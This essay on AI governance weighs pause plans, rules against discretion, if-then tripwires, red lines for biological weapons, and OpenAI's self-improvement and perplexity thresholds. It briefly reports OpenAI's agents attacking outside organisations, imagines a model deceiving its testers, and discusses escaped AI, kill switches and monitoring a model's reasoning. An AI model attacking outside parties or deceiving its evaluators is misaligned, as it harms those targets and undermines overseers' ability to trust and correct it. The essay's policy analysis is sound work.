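The plan's supporters do not think a longer pause is always safer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a little of the plan, gives several reasons to hurry. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, but a secret project could use the rest and become dangerous after a decade or more. Like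 Carlsmith, the blogger also worries that technical progress would make secret projects easier and that other dangers, such as nuclear war, would continue during a pause.

Kokotajlo also warned that if countries keep building data centres during the pause and the deal then collapses, they will resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The pause would then have made the final race faster. Plan A therefore requires that the data centres built since the deal began be destroyed if it fails. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the United States might build its own in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

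This would restore something like the old balance, but with a drawback that grows every year. In the plan's scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a dividend from the AI economy supports the public. By then, destroying the new data centres would presumably ruin the country that lost them. Its government might do almost anything to prevent that, and a rival with a kill switch would have enormous power over it.

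Publishing research has a similar difficulty. It makes hidden faults easier to find and discourages companies from racing for secrets they could not keep, but it also gives any secret project access to every published discovery. Plan A tries to keep progress reversible, yet it would depend on publication, which cannot be undone. It may still be better than its rivals, as its supporters believe, but it replaces some trade-offs with others.

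### Measures that help on most views

A more modest approach is to leave the disputed choices aside. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd looked for measures that would help, or at least do little harm, according to many views of AI, and among these he favoured the ones few people were working on. His eleven priorities include alignment research, independent tests of what models can do, better security at AI companies and protection against engineered pandemics.

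The pandemic measures fit the description best. Laboratories could regularly sequence the genetic material in sewage and issue a warning when any unfamiliar sequence began to multiply. Governments could stockpile protective equipment for essential workers and clean the air in public buildings. The main cost of these measures is money, and they would be useful whether AI helped terrorists make a virus or AI stalled and the next pandemic came from a bat.

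Other items on the list are harder to keep neutral. Todd wants an off-switch for AI chips because nobody today could quickly find and shut down all the computers an escaped AI system was using. But whoever controlled the switch could use it against a political opponent or a foreign economy. Todd also wants to prevent any company or government from gaining unchecked power, so the switch would need safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone uses it. Those safeguards would make it slower to use in an emergency.

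Todd acknowledges that every intervention has drawbacks and "could easily make things worse", but his approach is still a good guide to what should come first. Suppose the least disputed measures took 5 points off every number in the table. The average risk of a pause would fall from 25 per cent to 20, and the average risk of every other policy would also fall by 5 points. The differences between the policies would not change, so choosing between them would be just as hard.

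### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments regulate AI lightly for now and spend heavily on the staff, information and legal powers they might need later. Governments would thus postpone the hard choice while they become better at making it. Winter and Bullock assume that AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, that some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that building the capacity for it takes years.

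The idea depends on option value, the benefit of being able to act later without having to. Keeping an option open is worth some added risk if useful information will arrive while there is still time to act. In the table, a perfect signpost reduced the average risk by 8.3 points, so a government should accept at most that much added risk to keep its choice open until the signpost appears.

Winter and Bullock argue that these measures would hardly reduce innovation. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Protecting whistleblowers places little burden on companies unless they want to punish employees for reporting a danger. Governments could also hire more experts than they need today and keep a reserve of industry specialists for emergencies. Because the stakes are so high, Winter and Bullock would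 spend almost without limit on such measures, even if any particular one had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted.

They are probably right that safety and innovation hardly conflict for these measures. In its announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026), their institute, LawAI, granted that some safety measures hinder innovation and claimed only that one class of policies avoids the problem.

Other trade-offs return as soon as governments acquire the new powers. Winter and Bullock want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers, because technology changes quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. An agency could have updated the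 definition much faster than lawmakers. But voters have less control over agencies. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this and would limit what legislatures delegate.

Winter and Bullock also left wider emergency powers off their list, although a government might badly need them if an AI system escaped. They were concerned that a government would use such powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Their example was the American defence department's dispute with Anthropic, in which they thought officials were abusing powers of this kind to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Winter and Bullock accept a slower response in exchange for less risk of abuse. That seems reasonable, but it is the familiar trade-off between control and concentrated power.

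A harder objection is that waiting is itself a policy, with its own risks. Companies continue to race while governments prepare, so the risks during that period are closest to those of keeping the lead. Winter and Bullock reply that early rules are often mistaken and hard to repeal. For example, personal computers soon made most of Congress's 1992 law on home taping obsolete. This is a good reason to avoid detailed rules about technology that does not exist yet, but some results of waiting are also hard to undo. A government cannot recall model weights that a company has published, and a chance to make a deal with China may not come again.

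Winter and Bullock admit that preparation could stop being enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. They were writing in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations. They never set a threshold for moving from preparation to regulation, so we can't tell whether that incident met it. They recommend conditional rules that take effect when a stated trigger occurs, but leave open what the trigger should be. A government that hasn't decided this can always find a reason to wait for better evidence. When Bullock (2026) summarised the proposal for the newsletter AI Frontiers in July, one reader replied that the harder problem was deciding when to use the option.

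## Why write the conditions down in advance instead of judging when the time comes?

An official who waits can still do whatever a rule would have required, and will know more by then. Economists used to make this point about central banks. Fischer (1988) recounted that, until 1977, discretion (the freedom to decide case by case) therefore seemed at least as good as a rule in every case.

A rule can take new evidence into account. *Rules vs. Discretion*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, points out that a rule can require the same action in all circumstances or different actions in different circumstances. A flat ban on some kind of AI system is a rule of the first kind, while an if-then commitment is of the second, since the response depends on what a model can do. With either kind, people choose the response before they know the facts.

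### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that discretion can do worse than a rule even if officials are well informed and want exactly what the public wants. Suppose a country would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But everyone can see that once the houses exist, the government will decide that protecting them is worth the cost. So people build the houses, and army engineers build the levees. A law against building there would have avoided both expenses.

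A plan that is best today can stop being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977), which analyzed it, was one of two articles that won Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

In the first of two periods, the public makes a choice, x₁, partly by guessing what policy, π₂, the government will choose in the second. By the time an official picks π₂, x₁ has already happened, so the official treats it as fixed and ignores the effect that the expected π₂ had on it. Discretion gives the best result only if that effect is zero, or if changing x₁ would not affect society's welfare.

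Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment equals u* + λ(expected inflation − actual inflation), where u* is the economy's natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive number. A government can push unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expected. But people know the government is tempted to do this, so they come to expect the inflation. Expected inflation then equals actual inflation, and unemployment returns to u* while inflation stays high. A government that had to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment without the inflation.

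The officials in this model are competent and take the whole future into account. They still make bad decisions because nothing makes them consider how expectations of those decisions affected what people did earlier.

Something similar could happen with AI. A developer must decide well ahead of time whether to pay for security strong enough to protect a dangerous model. It has less reason to pay if it expects regulators to allow the finished model anyway because the model cost billions and hospitals want it. If the developer believes a rule will be applied, it has a reason to start early. The early hiring that Painter described suggests that even voluntary rules have this effect.

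The argument applies only where people act today on what they expect a government or company to do later. It doesn't show that following a rule is a better way to recognise a dangerous model than judging at the time. It also depends on people believing that the rule will be followed. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a breach, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress's economic rules should take effect only after two years. Two years would be a very long time in AI, but Anthropic went to the other extreme, revising its new policy four times between February and July 2026.

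### Ulysses and the *Challenger*

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain self-binding, in which a person acts now to prevent a choice they expect to want later but would regret.

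Ulysses expects his own judgement to fail, whereas in Kydland and Prescott's model of time inconsistency the officials' goals stay the same. The leaders of an AI company might have the same worry as Ulysses. They may sincerely intend to hold back a dangerous model, then find the reasons for releasing it much more persuasive once a rival is about to release something similar.

Safety commitments are probably easier to win before the model they cover exists. A former OpenAI researcher recalled that an early draft of the company's safety policy did not say whether it would release a model at the highest level of risk. A senior executive suggested that the company might want to. Several employees argued that it should commit not to release such a model unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that commitment. The employees might have had a harder time if the model had been finished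 and customers had been waiting.

Ulysses could not untie himself, though, and his crew could not hear him plead. A company that can amend its own policy has no such protection. Elster later doubted that self-binding describes politics well, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions often aim to bind others. An AI company might likewise favour a red line because it would hold back competitors.

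People can get used to a danger so gradually that they stop seeing it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had first found hot gas damage to a seal after a flight in 1981, although the design was supposed to prevent any such damage. Because that flight had returned safely, they analysed the damage, decided that it was an acceptable risk and kept flying. Each safe return made the next damaged seal look more normal.

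On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

If NASA had written a rule in 1981 that grounded the shuttle after any damage to a seal, the crew might have been saved. But Vaughan also found that most of the people involved had followed NASA's procedures, so having rules was not enough. A written limit gives little protection if the person under pressure to launch can also waive it. NASA formally restricted launches in 1985 because of the seals, and the manager responsible for the boosters then waived the restriction for flight after flight.

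AI developers could get used to danger in much the same way. If a model deceives its testers and nothing terrible follows, the next model that does so may seem less alarming. A limit written before the first incident at least records how people saw the danger before they got used to it.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event will be so alarming that everyone agrees to act. If one did occur, nobody would need a written limit. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do intellectual work of all kinds about as well as people can.

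In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. People looked to one another for signs of alarm and saw none, because everyone was trying to look calm.

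Yudkowsky thinks people leave when a fire alarm rings mainly because they know that leaving won't look silly. The alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected the signs of AGI to be like the smoke, always open to argument.

Yudkowsky's historical examples suggest that even experts can fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. However, Yudkowsky picked these examples and did not count the experts who got it right.

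He also asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One thought AI would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on a test of language understanding. A few months later, a breakthrough raised the best score to about 70 per cent. The prediction still held but looked much less safe.

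Yudkowsky concluded that people should start safety work at once. His argument also gives a reason to want tripwires, though he did not propose them, because people who sign an if-then commitment agree beforehand which warning signs will require action. One reader of the essay similarly suggested that a group could choose a somewhat arbitrary milestone in AI and rehearse its response, since people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood.

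A tripwire can fail if every sign is arguable, because the people who have to stop can argue that the model hasn't really reached it. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that AI has passed several milestones that people once proposed as warnings, including winning at Go and creating art, without any general agreement that AGI was imminent.

Events in 2026 suggest that Yudkowsky was partly wrong, because the heads of AI companies could evidently talk about the danger without looking foolish. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations in July, Amodei publicly called for slower development, and the heads of two rival companies responded favourably. But they had not agreed beforehand what such an incident would require, and people were still arguing about that months later.

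### Experiments on if-then plans

Psychologists call a plan of the form "if Y happens, I will do X" an implementation intention. *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 independent tests of such plans, with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the tests compared people who had made a plan with people who had only set a goal. The planners did better by an average of 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65), which psychologists regard as a medium-to-large effect. The plans also helped people abandon failing courses of action.

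Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, combined 642 tests and found smaller effects for most purposes, ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the overall average was 0.36, and it fell to 0.15 under a strict correction for bias in the published evidence. The last column of this table converts each figure into the share of non-planners whom the average planner would outperform, assuming results follow a bell curve.

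| Estimate | Effect (d) | Non-planners outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, all outcomes | 0.65 | 74% |
| 2024, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| 2024, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61% |
| 2024, all outcomes, strict correction | 0.15 | 56% |

With no effect at all, the last column would show 50 per cent, so the most cautious estimate is small but still positive.

Results outside the laboratory vary a great deal. In a study of 114 women at an English medical practice, 92 per cent of those who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended, compared with 69 per cent of the others. Both groups were already keen to go. Another study covered 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Turnout was 43.8 per cent among those assigned a call about their voting plans and 42.9 per cent among those assigned no call, although the callers never reached many of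 the people on their list.

This evidence concerns individuals pursuing their own goals, not organisations facing competition. A plan helps a person notice the right moment and start acting without much further thought. An AI company will probably notice when its model fails a safety test. The greater risk is that it decides the losses from stopping would be too large. The larger review also found that plans worked better for people who were highly motivated to reach the goal, which is discouraging if a company's motivation fades as the expected losses grow.

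Experiments with small groups come a little closer. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer had groups make investment decisions and plan in advance to take a neutral observer's view. Groups with such a plan put less money into a failing project, according to *Planning and Performance in Small Groups*. But their members didn't stand to lose a market to a rival if they stopped investing.

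In the larger review, plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form and when people rehearsed them, so a company that has written a red line would probably do well to practise stopping.

### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on the risk

A more political reason to write conditions early is that people who disagree widely about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, called this an appealing compromise, because people who expect a dangerous ability soon also expect the protections to apply soon, while the others expect the commitment to require little more than testing. Two people who disagree about whether to slow AI today might easily agree on what should happen if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

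The bargain works best for people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive, and less well for people who disagree about what to do once it does. Karnofsky acknowledged that no test can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so someone who thinks the danger is huge and imminent may find any such commitment too weak. At the other extreme, some people doubt that anyone can usefully weigh a technology's costs and benefits in advance. Karnofsky also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

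The other advantage he claimed is that an if-then commitment doesn't slow AI before there is a reason to. In the 2026 discussion of Anthropic's revised policy, a defender of such commitments argued that a global pause in 2023 would have come too early, because researchers would have lost many chances to learn about AI safety and the risk of catastrophe would hardly have fallen. The defender thought a pause at the point implied by Anthropic's original policy would have been better. Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

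A critic in that discussion partly agreed, writing that a short pause in 2023 would have achieved little by itself but might have made later pauses much more likely, because governments and companies would have had some practice in stopping. Nobody can now test either claim, but lack of practice is a real drawback of waiting for a tripwire, since the first attempt to stop might then come when stopping matters most.

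### The case for discretion

A written rule is limited by what people knew when they wrote it. Karnofsky himself described work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. The worst danger might be one nobody had thought of. An official with discretion could respond to it at once, while one bound by a list might have to change the list first.

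The wrong event can also trigger a rule. Some people once believed that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. If a government had therefore agreed to act when a computer beat the champion, it would have had to act in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, although the program's methods were of little use outside chess. Today's tests can also mislead, because a model may pass after seeing similar questions in training, or fail because the testers didn't know how to get its best performance. Checking a rule against past events before it takes effect can expose some of these mistakes, but only the kinds that have already happened.

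Some harms, such as a gradual loss of privacy or a slow concentration of power, have no clear moment at which to act and could do great damage without reaching a tripwire. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments suited catastrophes that people can see coming and prevent. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thought it might be better to watch for trouble and react.

Finally, people can use a rule to postpone action. A company that has promised to act when a model becomes dangerous can tell legislators that they needn't act before then. In 2026, critics of Anthropic's policy argued more broadly that conditional policies had taken up effort that could have gone into slowing AI directly, for example by making developers liable for harm or stopping the construction of data centres. Defenders replied that testing models and adding safeguards had changed how companies behaved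 and had influenced rules in California and the EU, whereas campaigns for an immediate pause had failed. The defenders' approach has the better record so far, but we don't know what the critics' approach would have achieved with the same effort.

Judging when the time comes can delay action as easily as written conditions can, and with less embarrassment. Yudkowsky imagined hearing that aliens would land in thirty years. He argued that anyone who said it was too early to prepare should be able to give a schedule of what to do and when, and that someone without one was probably just procrastinating. An if-then commitment at least gives other people a schedule they can check.

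### When does a rule beat a later judgement?

A written rule works better than judging at the time if pressure causes more mistakes than the extra knowledge prevents. In an invented example, a company faces many cases in which it ought to stop. A written rule gets 20 per cent of them wrong because nobody could foresee everything. Leaders who judge at the time know more and misread only 10 per cent. But in 30 per cent of the remaining cases, they see that they should stop and give in to pressure. That adds 27 percentage points, so they get 37 per cent of cases wrong, compared with 20 per cent for the rule.

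If leaders give way in only 10 per cent of the rest, pressure adds 9 percentage points to their error rate. This brings it to 19 per cent, slightly lower than the rule's. The two methods do equally well when leaders give way about 11 per cent of the time.

This assumes that the company obeys its rule. The rule also loses its advantage if the company overrides it too often in cases where it is right. Compared with leaders who would give way 30 per cent of the time, that happens once the company overrides the rule in just over 21 per cent of those cases.

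The rule looks worse in cases where the company should carry on. Suppose that it wrongly stops the company in 20 per cent of those cases, and that leaders would wrongly want to stop in 10 per cent. Pressure to release helps here, because if leaders give way to it 30 per cent of the time, they stop needlessly in only 7 per cent of cases. The rule would therefore prevent many dangerous releases but cause more needless delays. Those delays are worth accepting if the danger is an engineered pandemic, but not if it is a model that gives bad tax advice.

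A company could also write down when it will stop to think and leave the decision open. In three experiments by Doerflinger and colleagues (2017), one using a standard investment task and two based on poker, people who had planned to deliberate at a critical point were less likely to stick with a failing course. An AI developer could promise to halt training whenever a model reached a certain test result, and to restart only after a review. The reviewers would have the latest evidence, but they would also feel pressure to carry on, so it would help to include people who gain nothing from the model's release.

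## What does a usable red line have to say?

Almost any developer could promise "We will stop if AI becomes dangerous," because nobody could ever show that the developer had broken the promise. A usable red line must specify what the developer will observe, how much of it is too much, who measures it, who decides, what stops, how soon, what ends the stop, and how the promise itself may change. A company could add these parts one at a time, as in the example here, which concerns biological weapons and uses made-up numbers.

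### Completing a vague promise

Nobody can measure danger directly, so the company must first choose something it can observe. Otherwise, every dispute about stopping becomes a dispute about what "dangerous" means. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. With this test, the promise becomes "We will stop if our model helps novices complete the simulation."

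Almost any good model will help a little, so the promise needs a threshold. Without one, the company can call a small improvement negligible while its critics call it alarming. Suppose the company picks a rise of 10 percentage points in the novices' success rate. It must also decide whether to stop if a trial is inconclusive. If 5 per cent of 200 novices succeed without the model and 8 per cent of another 200 succeed with it, the true rise is very probably under 10 points. With only 20 people in each group, the trial could not rule out a 10-point rise even if both groups did equally well. The company therefore has a reason to pay for a large trial if it must stop unless the trial rules out such a rise, but a reason to run a small one if it must stop only when the trial proves such a rise.

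A threshold can also stop being useful when its test does. The newsletter Understanding AI tracked scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent without cheating. A red line at 95 per cent would therefore look strict but never stop anything.

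A threshold based on speed needs a fixed baseline. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 7 months to about 3.5 for recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. "Twice the usual speed" would therefore mean a doubling every 3.5 months on the old baseline and about every seven weeks on the new one.

A usable red line also has to specify who measures. A developer that tests its own model has little reason to try hard to bring out the model's worst abilities. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The example company could likewise give an outside evaluator a version of the model that does not refuse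 dangerous requests.

Someone must then act on the result. If nobody has that job, people can keep discussing the evaluator's report while work continues. If a single manager can waive the limit, work could also continue, as space shuttle flights did under the same arrangement. The example company gives the job to a safety committee of its board, which can order the stop but cannot waive it.

"Stop" could mean ending sales, delaying release, halting staff use or halting the training of stronger models. A company that only delays release can still use the model to build its successor. That may be acceptable if the worry is terrorists, but it doesn't protect against loss of control.

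If a red line sets no deadline for acting, a company can prepare to act indefinitely without breaking its promise. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Two weeks is quick for such a judgement, but a red line should also specify what staff may do with a model in the meantime.

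A stop with no stated end may break down when people lose patience, or continue after the danger has gone. The example company will start again once outside testers have spent 30 days trying and failing to get past its safeguards.

Finally, people must be able to correct a red line, but not just as it starts to constrain a developer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, after Astra neared the critical threshold. The revision might make the rules stricter, but outsiders will find it hard to trust a limit that the company is redrafting while a model approaches it. Requiring advance notice of any loosening would help, as would a rule that the looser version never applies to a model already in training.

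The seven-word promise has now become this:

> Before we release a model, an outside evaluator will test whether it helps novices simulate making a biological weapon. If the evaluator cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model raises their success rate by 10 percentage points or more, our board's safety committee will order a stop within 48 hours. We will then not release the model or train a stronger one until outside testers have tried for 30 days to get past our safeguards and failed. Until the committee has the result, only the staff testing the model may use it. We may tighten this rule at any time, but we may loosen it only after six months' public notice, and never for a model already in training.

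### An escalation ladder

The rule still gives the company only two options, normal work or a full stop. People hesitate to order a full stop on weak evidence, and strong evidence takes months to collect. An escalation ladder lets them start with a less disruptive step.

| Level | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model matches trained biologists on written questions about laboratory problems | The company restricts the model to testers and starts the novice trial within 14 days |
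| 2 | The trial cannot rule out a 10-point rise in novices' success | The company holds back the model and stops training stronger ones until outside testers fail for 30 days to get past its safeguards |
| 3 | Someone gets past the safeguards after release, or steals the model's weights | Within 24 hours the company withdraws the model, alerts the government and halts all frontier training until an outside review confirms that it has fixed the fault |

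The first level provides the information needed for the second. It will often be a false alarm, but the only consequences are a trial and a few weeks' delay. The company also needs a rule for skipping levels. If a thief takes the weights before the novice trial has finished, the company should go straight to level 3.

The third level has a different weakness. Part of the harm may be beyond repair by the time its condition is met, since withdrawing a model does nothing about a stolen copy. If every level had a condition like this, the ladder would only record accidents after they happened.

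### Karnofsky's six tripwires

The biological example resembles one in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), an early template for deciding what red lines should cover. Karnofsky thought the companies' first policies left too much room for interpretation. OpenAI's, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" without defining it.

He listed six abilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert, and helping a state with moderate resources build far more damaging weapons than it otherwise could. Two concern hacking: greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

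To qualify, an ability had to pose a plausible threat and perhaps arrive fairly soon. It had to be hard to protect against, because a company can adopt easy protections at once without a conditional promise. It also had to carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in losses, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The damage threshold excluded some harms that society could adapt to. If AI made fraud easier, for example, banks might improve their detection before losses grew too large.

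Karnofsky's last requirement was that the description help people design a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could run within a year or so. A model that passes might still be harmless, but nobody would have a practical way to show it. Karnofsky argued that developers should then probably act as if the model had reached the tripwire.

Karnofsky's sketch covered what to observe and where to set the threshold. He deliberately left out enforcement, transparency and accountability, so anyone using the sketch still had to decide who would measure and who would order a stop.

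No single list has replaced it. Companies now define their own levels, and some definitions have become more concrete. A model reaches OpenAI's critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. The self-improvement threshold, OpenAI's version of Karnofsky's sixth tripwire, is much harder to apply than the one for hacking.

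### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

A leading indicator changes before the event people care about, and a lagging indicator confirms it afterwards. Economists treat building permits as a leading indicator of construction because builders need them before they start. Completed houses are a lagging indicator. In the ladder above, the written biology test is a leading indicator and the theft of the weights is a lagging one.

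OpenAI's framework uses one leading and one lagging indicator. In the April 2025 wording, a model reaches the critical level if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model causing "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" (for example, four weeks per generation), and doing so "sustainably for several months". If either indicator is met, OpenAI promises the same halt in development as at the critical level for hacking.

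In May 2026 a critic on the forum LessWrong complained that this threshold would fire only after about three years' worth of progress, and that OpenAI had left its terms undefined. The three-year estimate depends on how many months "several" means. At five times the 2024 pace, three months bring 15 months' worth of progress and six months bring two and a half years' worth. Three years' worth would take about seven months, which is towards the high end of "several", and OpenAI could have built seven or eight generations of models by then. But even three months, the shortest reasonable reading, allows more than a year's worth of progress before the lagging indicator fires.

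The critic overlooks the leading indicator, which is supposed to be triggered first. But the critic is right that the order depends on what "superhuman" means. An agent might run experiments faster than any person but choose them badly. OpenAI does not specify a test or say whether the comparison is with an average scientist or the best one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in December 2026 that models helped researchers turn ideas into results but did not yet drive a research programme, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). By his account, the company had not reached the threshold, but outsiders had no way to verify this.

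The leading indicator is also very close to something OpenAI wants to achieve. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals. Reaching the red line might be almost the same event as achieving that goal, which would make it a difficult time to ask anyone to stop.

A red line could at least define "generational" with a number. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1. If the step from o1 to o3 is one generation, a generation would be about 4.4 points. But given the margins of error around the two scores, the gap could be anywhere from under 2 points to more than 7, so an evaluator would have trouble confirming one such step every four weeks.

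Better leading indicators would track how much of the research AI does. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Anthropic has begun to publish estimates of how much of its AI research AI performs. Either number could trigger an early level of a ladder. Both can mislead, since an agent may spend days on useless experiments, and a human who works for ten minutes may make the only decision that matters. An evaluator could also count how often agents take a research idea from proposal to confirmed result without human help, which would measure the danger more directly.

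### Perplexity, with a small example

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested measuring progress more directly. Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach the model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

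Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 before it saw them. Their product is 0.04, and the fourth root of that is about 0.447, a kind of average probability. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, or about 2.24. The model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

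Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss is −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N. Here it is 0.80.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is almost exactly 2 and the model would be about as unsure of the next token as of a coin toss. He wrote that he did not know what those abilities would be.

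OpenAI's chief scientist prefers perplexity to ordinary tests because he thinks the tests are open to interpretation and easy to game, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). He also believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, whether people or AI systems do the research. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone for that monitoring is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

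This is still only part of a red line, because Pachocki named something to observe and a rough condition for going further, but didn't set a limit or say who would judge compliance. Davidmanheim (2026) criticised the idea in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, and later noted that OpenAI staff had replied that it was not yet a specific proposal.

The measure does reveal changes of speed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. On this measure, OpenAI had exceeded the fivefold speed-up in its self-improvement threshold for about nine months. That doesn't show that it had crossed the threshold, which also requires an AI model to have caused the improvement, and loss falling seven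 times as fast doesn't mean that ability is growing seven times as fast. But two people could apply the same threshold to the same company and reach opposite conclusions, which supports the LessWrong critic's second complaint.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Kaplan compared four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

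| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

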